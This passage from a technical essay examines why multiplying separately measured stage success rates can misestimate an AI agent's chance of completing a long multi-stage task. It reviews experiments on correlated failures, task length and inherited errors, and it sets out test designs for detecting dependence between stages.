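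| Stages | Product of the means | Mean of the product, evidence worth 10 attempts | Mean of the product, evidence worth 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.176 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

With the weaker evidence and ten stages, the evaluator should give the agent about a 3% chance of completing its next run, more than five times the product of the means. Most of the difference comes from the possibility that the agent's success rate per stage is well above 0.6.

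Testing each stage separately removes part of the problem. A lucky series of attempts at stage 1 does not make the estimate for stage 2 too high, and if the errors are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. But some sources of error affect every stage. The evaluator may have written weak prompts, allowed too few tokens or tested an older version of the model. If the results underestimate the agent for one of these reasons, they probably do so at several stages.

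Choi reports that in many plant studies the correlation has made very little difference to the total risk. One reason is that many different combinations of failures contribute to that total, and most do not rely heavily on shared data. Another is that plants add their own records, so fewer estimates come from the same source. An agent's task may have only one chain of stages, all dependent on the same uncertain ability, so the correlation could have a much larger effect.

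Choi also warns that analysts who ignore the correlation may discard a combination of failures because its estimated probability looks negligible. An evaluator who multiplies only the mean stage rates could make the same mistake with a long attack path.

Wilson and Hunt (2000) argued that the usual treatment overestimates how often groups of components fail, and that assuming uncorrelated data gives a more realistic answer. For an agent, the right treatment depends largely on whether the stages share one unknown. Two stages that need the same skill probably do. If they need different skills, the evaluator may have overestimated one and underestimated the other, and using a single uncertain p for both would make the mean of the product too high.

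## What do agent experiments show about dependence between stages?

The calculations so far show how large the error in a product estimate could be, but measuring it for a real agent requires results from whole runs as well as from separate stages. Højmark and colleagues compared the two for the milestone method in 2024, and the error they found did not come from common causes.

### The milestone method against whole runs

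Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The agents had to use a terminal, run Python code and solve logic or maths problems, and each step depended on the result of the previous one. They ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo, both now long out of date. The agents attempted each task 100 times from start to finish and each of its milestones 100 times.

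The experimenters graded whole runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and then the correct final answer. The product estimates were accurate under this rule. Only one of the ten measured success rates fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval of its estimate, and even a perfect method would have at least one such miss about 22% of the time. Under the second rule, only the final answer counted. The product estimates were consistently too low under this rule, and seven of the ten measured rates fell outside their intervals.

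Højmark and colleagues attribute the low product to alternative solution paths, which it leaves out. The two grading rules support this explanation because they give different results only for runs with a correct final answer but a missing, wrong or misplaced milestone value. In some of these runs, the agent may have made a mistake and later corrected it. A common cause would not explain the pattern, since it would have made the product too low under the strict rule as well.

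The good result under the strict rule does not show that the stages were independent. Each task was a single instance, and the agent began each later milestone from one of its own successful runs, so the experimenters multiplied conditional stage rates, as the chain rule requires. Neither condition holds when an evaluator tests many instances from human-written start states, so dependence between stages could bias that evaluator's estimate.

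### Two agents on one mission

Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose proofs about joint success came up earlier, tested independence directly. They gave pairs of AI agents 18,000 short retail and financial jobs, called missions, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or screening against a watchlist. The first agent handed its work to the second, and the mission succeeded only if both followed all their strict rules. Ordinary code marked the results, so any dependence could not have come from an AI judge's errors. They registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the main results.

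The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second ran on the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or Google's Gemma 3. Each pairing completed 6,000 missions.

When both agents used Mistral Small, the first passed 60.6% of missions and the second 62.9%. Both agents passed 3,582 of the same missions (59.7%), compared with about 2,284 (38.1%) expected if their results had been independent. The joint rate could not have exceeded 60.6%, the lower of the two pass rates, so the dependence was almost as strong as it could be. The second agent passed 98.6% of missions when the first had passed and 8% when the first had failed.

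The formula for two stages in the beta-factor model gives the probability of a shared failure:

c = 1 − 0.381/0.597 = 0.362

Dividing by the average of the two failure rates, 0.383, gives a beta of about 0.95. The IAEA's screening value for nuclear equipment is 0.1. The same calculation for all three pairings gives:

| Second agent's model | First agent passes | Second agent passes | Product | Both pass | Implied beta |
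|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 0.606 | 0.629 | 0.381 | 0.597 | 0.95 |
| Smaller Mistral model | 0.608 | 0.492 | 0.299 | 0.481 | 0.84 |
| Google's Gemma 3 | 0.621 | 0.631 | 0.392 | 0.583 | 0.88 |

Using a different model for the second agent weakened the dependence, but most of it remained. The product was still too low by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6. The betas in the last two rows are hard to compare because the smaller Mistral model failed much more often than its partner. In that model's row, the better agent's failure rate limits beta to 0.87. On a measure that allows for different failure rates, Bhardwaj and colleagues found significantly less dependence between different models than between two copies of one model. Whether the second model came from the same company made no consistent difference.

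Some of this dependence could come from the handoff. If the first agent passes on a wrong total, the second may fail even if it would have got the total right by itself. The researchers therefore also tested agents that received the mission separately and never saw each other's work. In a design with three such agents, two always used Mistral Small. When at least one of those two failed, both failed 83–85% of the time. The figure in the handoff experiment was 90%, compared with about 24% expected if the agents had failed independently. Handoff errors may have added to the dependence, but they cannot be the only source. The tests without a handoff were secondary parts of the study, with about 1,300 missions for each version of the three-agent design.

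A smaller test suggests that the dependence extends beyond pairs. All four copies of one model passed together in 53% of 717 missions. Four independent agents would each have needed a pass rate of about 85% to match that, well above the 61–63% that Mistral Small achieved in the main experiment.

In another secondary test, however, the product was close to the joint success rate despite strong dependence, because both agents nearly always passed. Across 1,901 missions, one agent failed 1.7% of the time and the other 5.9%. The published statistics imply that the second agent failed on all 33 missions that the first one failed, which is the strongest dependence possible at those rates. The joint success rate was 0.941 and the product 0.924, a difference of 2%.

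A beta of 0.95 would be a poor default for the stages of an agent's task. The missions came from six generators, each producing a different kind of job. If the models failed nearly all missions of two kinds and passed most of the others, the pooled results would show strong dependence even if there were little within each kind. Both agents also worked on the same mission, so a rule that confused one would probably confuse the other. Stages such as mapping a network and stealing a password have less in common. In some respects, though, successive stages of one agent's run might depend on each other more than the two agents' results did, since the stages can share a plan and a full record of earlier work.

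The models were also small, and each answer was limited to 160 tokens, about a paragraph. Bhardwaj and colleagues publish software that certifies the reliability of agent systems without assuming independence, so they have some interest in finding that the assumption fails. They registered the main test in advance and released the code, which reduces that concern. Their results are good evidence that AI agents can share far more of their failures than pumps do, but an evaluator would still have to measure the dependence between the stages of a particular task.

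### Ord's half-life and the falling failure rate

Success rates on tasks of different lengths provide less direct evidence. METR measures a task's length by estimating how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If a long task is a chain of short steps, how success falls with length may give some evidence of how the steps are related.

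The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest possibility in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t is then:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

T is the time horizon, which acts as a half-life. This is a product estimate over minutes instead of stages, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks.

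Ord compared this curve with METR's results on 170 tasks. The constant rate implies that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those on which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise. His curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

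The results for people did not fit a constant failure rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate predicts 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's Forethought essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.) Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the data mixed people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant failure rate, the average success rate would fall more slowly than a single half-life implies, as in the earlier mixture of easy and hard instances.

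Later analyses found a similar pattern for AI agents. Zhao quotes Ord's conclusion in 2026 that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao also cites estimates by Hamilton, who used a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

Here s sets the time scale, and κ (kappa) describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.7, a model with a one-hour time horizon would complete about 5% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 0.4% under a constant rate.

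It is tempting to conclude that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the early steps are the hardest. But Zhao proved in November 2026 that varied difficulty can produce exactly the same curve. METR fits its data with a log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

In this formula, h is the time horizon and β (unrelated to the beta factor) controls how steeply success falls. When β is 1 or less, the curve is an average of constant-rate curves, so every task could have a constant failure rate, with the rate higher on some tasks than on others.

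The case β = 1 is easy to check. In this worked illustration, the time horizon is one hour, and the failure rate λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 per hour. The agent completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over the tasks gives:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × e^(−λ) dλ = 1/(1 + t)

| Task length | Half-life of one hour on every task | Constant rate on each task, varying between tasks |
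|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

In this example, the agent does not become less likely to fail as it works on a task. The overall failure rate falls only because the tasks it is still succeeding on after several hours are mostly easy. The second curve also puts the 80% success point at exactly a quarter of the time horizon, close to METR's ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but one noisy ratio is not enough evidence to choose between the two curves.

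Zhao proved the same result for Weibull curves with a κ of 1 or less. If difficulty varies enough, the curve could even come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent works. Task-length data alone therefore cannot show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task.

The explanation matters to an evaluator who estimates success on long tasks by multiplying success rates from short ones. If failure rates fall during each task, the estimate is too low for any long task. If failure rates are constant within each task but differ between tasks, the estimate can be right for a particular task and still be far too low for the average.

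### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations, because the task's difficulty stays the same across runs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. It is the source of the earlier finding that a model's runs on a METR task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with a prediction of about 60%.

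That prediction assumes that runs are independent, that a model's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a person, and that the fitted curve gives this chance correctly. Independent runs could therefore still produce the extra agreement if some tasks are harder for the model than others of the same length. This seems the most likely explanation, since separate runs have no obvious way to affect each other.

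Other results in the paper support this. Nguyen and Fithian found that, among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, human time is a weak predictor of how hard a task is for AI. They also fitted a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, and they still had to include a term for extra agreement between runs. A single difficulty score for each task and a single ability score for each model do not fully describe how tasks and models interact. A task may suit one model but not another that is equally capable overall.

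Varied difficulty does not account for everything in METR's data, however. Suppose that an agent has a constant failure rate λ on each task, and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. The chance of four successes in four runs is then:

(e^(−λt))⁴ = e^(−4λt)

This equals the chance of one success on a task four times as long with the same failure rate. The equality holds for every λ, so it also holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary time horizon.

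According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring agents to complete a task four times rather than once shortened their horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Making a task four times longer therefore hurt agents more than requiring them to complete it four times. Constant failure rates that vary between tasks can explain the shape of the horizon curve, but they cannot also explain this result.

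At least two explanations are possible. The failure rate may rise as the agent works, or long tasks may be harder per minute from the beginning. The second happened in Zhao's own experiments, where agents did worse on the same first steps when the task was longer. METR's data record only whether the agent completed each task, and Zhao proved that such data generally cannot distinguish between the two explanations. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need to record where each run failed.

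### Novices in a laboratory

An experiment with people provides both the success rate for each task and the joint success rate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on a set of biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

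The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants could attempt it even if they had failed the DNA task. An agent that begins from a reference start state gets the same kind of help.

Hong and colleagues report the differences and ratios between the groups, which are enough to work out the counts in this table:

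| Group | Cell culture | DNA assembly | Virus production | Product | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (76) | 42 | 14 | 9 | 1.2% | 5 (6.6%) |
| AI and internet (77) | 53 | 12 | 14 | 2.0% | 4 (5.2%) |

The joint success rate was about 5.5 times the product of the individual task success rates in the internet group and 2.7 times in the AI group. Across both groups, nine people completed all three tasks. If the tasks had been independent, the expected number would have been about 2.4, and the probability of nine or more would have been roughly 1 in 1,000.

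Part of this dependence came from the rules of the experiment. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so nobody could fail the first and pass the second. Among the 95 people who succeeded at cell culture, up to about six would have completed everything if DNA assembly and virus production were independent within each group. Nine people completed everything, and the difference could easily be chance.

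Another part of the dependence came from attendance. Of the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions, four completed the cell culture task, one completed virus production and none completed DNA assembly. Leaving early is close to the all-or-nothing shared failure in the beta-factor model, because a person who leaves can't complete any of their unfinished tasks. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the joint rate was about 4.1 times the product in the internet group and 2.1 times in the AI group.

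Differences in skill probably contributed too. Hong and colleagues compared statistical models of the results for all five tasks in the study, including two outside the main sequence. The models that allowed some participants to be better than others across tasks predicted the results better, even among regular attenders. In this respect, participants of different skill resemble task instances of different difficulty.

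When planning the study, the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and at virus production. They therefore predicted that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed at all three tasks, compared with 13.0% from multiplying their assumed rates for each task. The actual rate was much lower than both figures because DNA assembly and virus production were far harder than they had assumed.

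Multiplying the stage rates would also have given a misleading comparison between the groups. By that method, people with AI were about 1.6 times as likely to complete the sequence, but the observed rate was slightly lower with AI, a difference of one person that was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues used a model that covers all five tasks and allows for differences in skill. They estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the sequence by a factor of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

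## When is the product too high instead?

Shared difficulty makes the product estimate too low. It can also be too high, because a stage may be easier when the evaluator tests it alone than in the middle of a long run. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 90% of the time from a clean start, but passes each of the last three only 70% of the time in a full run. The product is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. If the stages are otherwise independent, the joint success rate is 0.9 × 0.7³, or 0.309.

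*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes measuring this gap by calculating the product from clean starts before running the whole task, then comparing that prediction with full runs. The paper cites an agent that scored 93.2% on work in scikit-learn, a Python library, when it took the tasks independently and 21.1% when it took them continuously. This drop doesn't prove that the later tasks became harder, because 22 independent tasks at 93.2% each would also give about 21% if the lower score counted only runs with every task right. An evaluator needs the product as a baseline to distinguish these two explanations.

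### What a clean start removes

A full run can make a late stage harder in at least four ways. The agent may inherit errors from its own earlier work. Its input is longer because the context window holds old commands, outputs and false leads. It may have used up much of its budget. It may also lack information that a reference start state would have supplied, such as a password it found earlier but didn't write down.

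A message limit is the simplest example. If an agent needs 60 messages for each of two stages and the limit is 100, it can pass either stage alone every time, so the product is 1 even though it can never pass both in one run.

*Benchmarking the Residual* treats repairing the agent's work, clearing its context and telling it the next goal as separate interventions, since each removes a different obstacle. A reference start state from a human solution often does all three at once, so if a stage is easier from that state, an evaluator can't tell which intervention made it easier.

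Some experiments change only the work inherited from earlier stages. *PCFBench* (2026) tests models on designing photonic devices, which control light. It runs the same sequence of stages with either correct inputs or the model's own earlier predictions. For one model, stage accuracies were 0.13–0.16 lower with its own predictions. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) lets one version of an agent act first and another take over from a fixed state, to separate the state an agent reaches from its ability to continue.

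Lost information can matter more than poorer work within a stage. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into long runs in which a model had to process each item and keep a counter. The blocks hurt the counter far more than the processing. A test that gives the agent the correct count at the start of each stage would miss most of that damage.

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) found both inherited errors and poorer work in a realistic setting. Their seven-stage pipeline turns videos of fruit flies into a statistical test of how activating certain neurons affects walking. Two coding agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on GPT-5.4, attempted each stage alone and then the whole pipeline, three times each.

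The Claude agent solved the last stage, the statistical comparison, when it attempted that stage alone, but neither agent ever passed it in a full run. When the experimenters reran the code from those full runs with correct outputs from all the earlier stages, the last stage passed in three of six cases, so inherited errors explain a large part of the failure.

Earlier mistakes cannot explain the failures in keypoint tracking, in which the agent trains a model to locate 21 points on a fly's body, because the experimenters graded this stage on separate test data that those mistakes could not affect. Both agents largely passed the stage when tested on it alone, but only one of six full runs passed it. The agents also did simpler work in the full pipeline. Claude trained its networks for fewer rounds, and the GPT agent left out a technique for varying the training data that it had used in every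 single-stage test. Nearly half of the model files submitted for two of the stages did not follow the format in the prompt.

This study cannot show how far off a product estimate would be. No agent passed the body-tracking stage in any setting, so the product and the joint success rate are both zero.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao isolated the effect of length by putting identical steps in a short task and a long one. The model receives a starting value x₀ and two lists of numbers, and must calculate a chain of values:

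xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

The 24-step task is the first half of the 48-step task, so any difference on those 24 steps must come from what surrounds them. Zhao fixed the hypotheses and analysis code before collecting each set of results, but recorded them in private dated files rather than a public registry.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 instances eight times each with 24 steps and eight times each with 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the shorter task and 573 of 800 (72%) of the longer one. The longer task lowered this success rate on 65 instances, raised it on 17 and made no difference on 18.

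Zhao tests this difference by comparing short and long runs of the same instance. If length had no effect, an instance's eight short runs and eight long runs would have the same success rate, and a lead of two successes for the short task would be as likely as the same lead for the long one. The test therefore keeps the size of each instance's difference, assigns its sign at random and recalculates the average. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 random assignments gave an average as large as the real one. The test requires no assumption about how difficulty varies between instances, but it does require all the runs to be independent.

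The effect appeared again on new instances. Qwen3-8B lost 14, 13 and 10 percentage points in three further comparisons. The original lengths were too easy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so its tasks had 48 and 96 steps, and it lost 31.5 points on the first 48. It gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 longer runs, including 21 in which it ran out of tokens. Counting all 69 as correct on the first 48 steps would still leave a loss of at least 22.8 points.

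The extra failures came after the opening steps. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B did equally well on the first six steps whether the task had 24 steps or 48, so an evaluator who compared only those steps would have seen no effect. On steps 19–24, however, its failure rate was 1.8% in the 24-step task and 13.4% in the 48-step task.

To find the cause, Zhao gave the model the longer lists but asked for only the first half of the values. This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so another version added that sentence to the short task. The total loss then splits into three parts:

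| Change | Points lost, Qwen3-8B | Points lost, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence added | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lists twice as long | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Twice as many values requested, extra sentence removed | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models, although they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, which is tiny compared with a real agent's context. They also led Qwen3-8B to write 1.4 times as much, so the difficulty could be finding the right entry or sustaining a longer calculation.

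Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25–48 as a new task, starting from the correct value of x₂₄, which is effectively a reference start state. The failure rate fell to 1.4–4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as in the ordinary 24-step task. This implies a success rate of 83–95% over the four blocks. But Zhao's statistics for full runs in the same experiment imply that at most 40% of those correct up to step 24 were still correct at step 48. Multiplying separately measured success rates for the two halves would therefore have overestimated the joint success rate by a factor of at least two.

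The fresh start removed both the longer lists and the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment does not show which mattered more. It also used an artificial arithmetic task and two small models, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for an agent attacking a network. But the experiment does show that the product can be far too high even when every stage rate is correct for the conditions in which the evaluator measured it.

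### Less reasoning for each task

In another version of Zhao's experiment, the steps were separate sums, so no step used an earlier result or inherited an error from it. Qwen3-8B still lost 3.6 points when the number of sums doubled.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, studied this effect by putting up to 20 unrelated problems in one prompt. They used only problems that the model had solved alone in three out of three attempts. They then retested the model on these problems alone, so that lucky successes during selection would not make its accuracy seem to fall when problems were combined. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions when ten of them shared a prompt, and most of the open models lost more. Nearly all the responses were well within the context window.

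The open models reasoned less about each problem when a prompt contained more of them. For a prompt with k problems, the reasoning per problem was roughly kᵐ times what the model used on that problem alone, with a median m of −0.54. In a ten-problem prompt, each problem would therefore get about 29% of the usual reasoning. The cut was similar for all problems, but it did the most harm to those that needed long reasoning.

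A drop of a few percentage points in each stage's success rate compounds over a long chain. In an invented example, an agent passes each of ten stages 99% of the time when the stage is tested alone, but 92% of the time when the stages are run together. Multiplying the rates from the separate tests gives an estimate of 0.90, but the actual rate of passing all ten stages together is 0.43 if the stages are independent.

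Shrinking effort is only part of the explanation. On Zhao's chain of calculations, the model wrote more tokens per step in the longer task (195 compared with 144) and still made more mistakes. And an agent that works through its stages one at a time may not shorten its reasoning as a model does when it sees ten questions at once.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over many turns, looking up one number to add each turn. They then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. The researchers judged each new total by whether it followed from the model's previous one, even if that one was wrong, so the drop came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.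 Larger models handled a long but correct history well, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Errors that cause later errors make the product of clean-start stage rates too high only when a stage can pass with a mistake in it. For example, an agent might map a network correctly but write down one wrong address that the grader never checks. In a strict chain, a run with one failed stage has already failed, so further failures cannot lower the joint success rate. That rate depends only on how often each stage succeeds when all earlier stages have passed.

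Some evidence suggests that such hidden mistakes are common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Since all 95 runs failed, they don't show how often successful runs contain similar faults.

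Reasoning before each answer may protect a model from its earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected by them, even when every previous answer was wrong. But *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong draft solutions made reasoning models more likely to make similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the drafts as wrong. The results may differ because the tasks differed. The Qwen3 models did not refer back to their earlier totals, whereas a draft answer to the same problem is hard to ignore.

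A clean test may not even show which instances are at risk. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compares results with the product more directly. Agents had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of an eight-link chain in 87% of attempts. If the next eight links had been as easy as the first eight and independent of them, it would have completed 16 links about 76% of the time, but it did so only 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed 27%, compared with a prediction of 45%. These are old models, but the shortfall is informative because differences in difficulty between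 chains would have pushed the results above the predictions.

Mittal also shortened the models' context in three other tasks, and success then fell faster as the tasks got longer. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. Both this result and Zhao's finding about longer lists can hold, because Zhao added material that the model had to search through, while Mittal removed parts of the history that the model may have relied on. A late stage can therefore become harder when the model has too much input or too little.

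### Why positive correlation does not explain a shortfall

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks grouped by how long each would take a person. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. Khanal and colleagues assumed that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one, so they predicted a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on long tasks, but the model completed only 22.2%. They attribute the gap to positive correlation between errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

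At fixed error rates, that kind of correlation has the opposite effect. If an agent's overall failure rate stays the same and it fails more often after a failure, it must fail less often after a success. Khanal and colleagues reach their conclusion through an inequality. For T steps that each fail with probability ε, and a covariance of ρε² between any two failures, they state:

P(all succeed) ≤ exp[−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2]

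A two-step case shows that this cannot be right. Let each step fail with probability 0.1 and let the covariance be 0.01. The inequality then gives a ceiling of exp(−0.21) ≈ 0.811. But both steps fail together with probability 0.1² + 0.01 = 0.02, so at least one fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.18. The success rate is therefore 0.82, which is above both the supposed ceiling and the 0.81 that independence would give.

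Their argument goes wrong when it moves from variance to success. Correlation increases the variance of the number of failures, as they show, but it doesn't change the average. The extra variance here comes from failures bunching together in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with none. If ten steps always fail together, and do so in 10% of runs, the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, compared with 35% if the steps failed independently. The inequality would cap the success rate at 0.6%.

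This mistake also affects the advice of Khanal and colleagues, who recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. At the same error rate, an agent with less correlated errors would usually finish fewer long tasks.

The shortfall that Khanal and colleagues highlight is not typical of their data either. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models completed more long tasks than predicted. Mistral 24B, for instance, completed 62.6%, against a prediction of 29.5%. They also cite Mistral Nemo, which completed 12.1% of medium tasks, against a prediction of 28.6%. It completed 12.1% of long tasks too, but the prediction for those was only 8.2%.

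Several other explanations fit the results for Qwen3 30B:

- **The number of steps.** In the coding examples that Khanal and colleagues describe, a successful short run takes 4–6 steps and a long one 15–25. If long tasks had 5.4 times as many steps as short ones, instead of four times, the prediction would be 22%.
- **Different tasks.** The long tasks are not short tasks joined together, and some groups may simply be harder per step. Qwen3 30B did better on very long tasks (34.3%) than on long ones, which a constant failure rate per step cannot explain.
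- **Limits on each run.** The test software stopped runs that reached a step limit, used 120,000 input tokens or kept repeating the same action. Such limits probably affect long tasks most.
- **Stage rates that change with length.** The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

Khanal and colleagues call this rise in early failures a "direct fingerprint" of correlated errors. But an agent still on its first subtask cannot carry over a mistake from an earlier one. The rise is better evidence that the first stage was harder in longer tasks, as in Zhao's experiments, although here the tasks also differed.

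### Two errors that can cancel

Correlation at fixed stage rates and a change in the rates themselves are separate errors. To keep them apart, let a stage's in-run rate be how often the agent would pass it, over all instances, under the conditions of a full run. Then:

joint success rate / product estimate = (joint success rate / product of in-run rates) × (product of in-run rates / product estimate)

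The first factor measures dependence and is above 1 when difficulty is shared. The second measures the change in conditions and is below 1 when full runs make stages harder.

The earlier mixture of easy and hard instances, with clean-start rates of 0.9 and 0.3, shows how they combine. In this worked illustration, the agent attempts four stages, and a full run reduces its chance at each stage after the first by the same proportion on every instance:

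| Reduction at later stages | Product estimate | Joint success rate | Joint rate divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.332 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.130 | 0.242 | 1.9 |
| 27% | 0.130 | 0.129 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.130 | 0.072 | 0.55 |

With a reduction of 27%, the product is almost exactly right even though both of its assumptions are badly wrong. An evaluator who checked it against full runs might wrongly conclude that the stages were independent and that clean starts made no difference. But the agreement depends on the number of stages. With ten stages and the same reduction, the agent would complete the task about 1.7 times as often as the product predicts.

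## How can an evaluator detect dependence?

An evaluator who tests each stage on a different set of instances cannot detect dependence. Suppose an agent passes stage 1 on 60 of 100 networks and stage 2 on 60 of 100 other networks. Those results fit any joint success rate from 20% to 60%, because no network has a result for both stages. Testing more networks this way would make the stage rates more precise, but would not show how often the agent passes both stages on the same network.

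### Three test designs

Stages can depend on each other for at least three reasons. An instance may be hard at several stages, the agent may make a choice early in a run that affects the rest of it, or a later stage may inherit errors from an earlier one. The main test designs differ in which of these they can detect:

| Design | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage on the same instances, from reference start states | Difficulty that several stages share | Choices that last through a run, inherited errors |
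| Several runs per instance | Differences between instances and, with a result for every stage, choices within a run | Whether a link within a run comes from a choice or an inherited error |
| Whole runs with recorded checkpoints | The combined effect of all three | Which of the three is responsible, and anything after a run's first failure |

In the first design, each stage starts fresh, so the agent cannot carry a poor plan or a wrong address from stage 1 into stage 2. Stages that look independent in this test may depend strongly on each other in a full run.

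Repeated runs on the same instance are most useful if the evaluator records every stage in every run, moving the agent to a reference start state after each failure. The evaluator can then pair a stage 1 result from one run with a stage 2 result from another run on the same instance. In an invented example, each stage succeeds in 60% of runs, both stages succeed in 45% of same-run pairs, and both succeed in 40% of pairs from different runs. If the stages were independent, both would succeed in 36% of pairs, 9 percentage points below the same-run rate. Differences between instances account for 4 of those points, and something within the run accounts for the other 5.

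Only the third design measures the stages under the conditions of a full run, and its last checkpoint gives the joint success rate directly. Its weakness is that a rising conditional success rate could mean either that only easy instances remain or that the later stages are easier for all instances.

Combining the first and third designs separates shared difficulty from the effects of a full run. Suppose, in another invented example, that an agent starting stage 2 from a reference state passes it on 60% of all instances, but on 75% of the instances where its full run passed stage 1. In those full runs, it passes stage 2 only 65% of the time. Shared difficulty accounts for the 15-point rise from 60% to 75%, and the conditions of a full run, including inherited errors, account for the 10-point drop to 65%. Comparing only 60% with 65% would show a 5-point difference, because the two effects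 partly cancel.

Zhao describes a check that needs only repeated whole runs and a checkpoint halfway through. It compares the chance that one run passes both halves with the chance that two separate runs on the same instance both pass the first half. Because the comparison is made within each instance, a mix of easy and hard instances cannot make the first figure lower than the second. In Zhao's first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the first figure was 49.5 percentage points lower, so on at least some instances the model was more likely to fail in the second half than in the first. Unlike the paired length test, this check requires only one version of each task.

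### Measuring the link between two stages

With results for two stages on the same instances, the evaluator counts how often both stages fail (a), only the first fails (b), only the second fails (c) and neither fails (d). In the first section's table of 100 instances, these counts were 25, 15, 15 and 45. The phi coefficient is the covariance of the two outcomes, rescaled so that it lies between −1 and 1:

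φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

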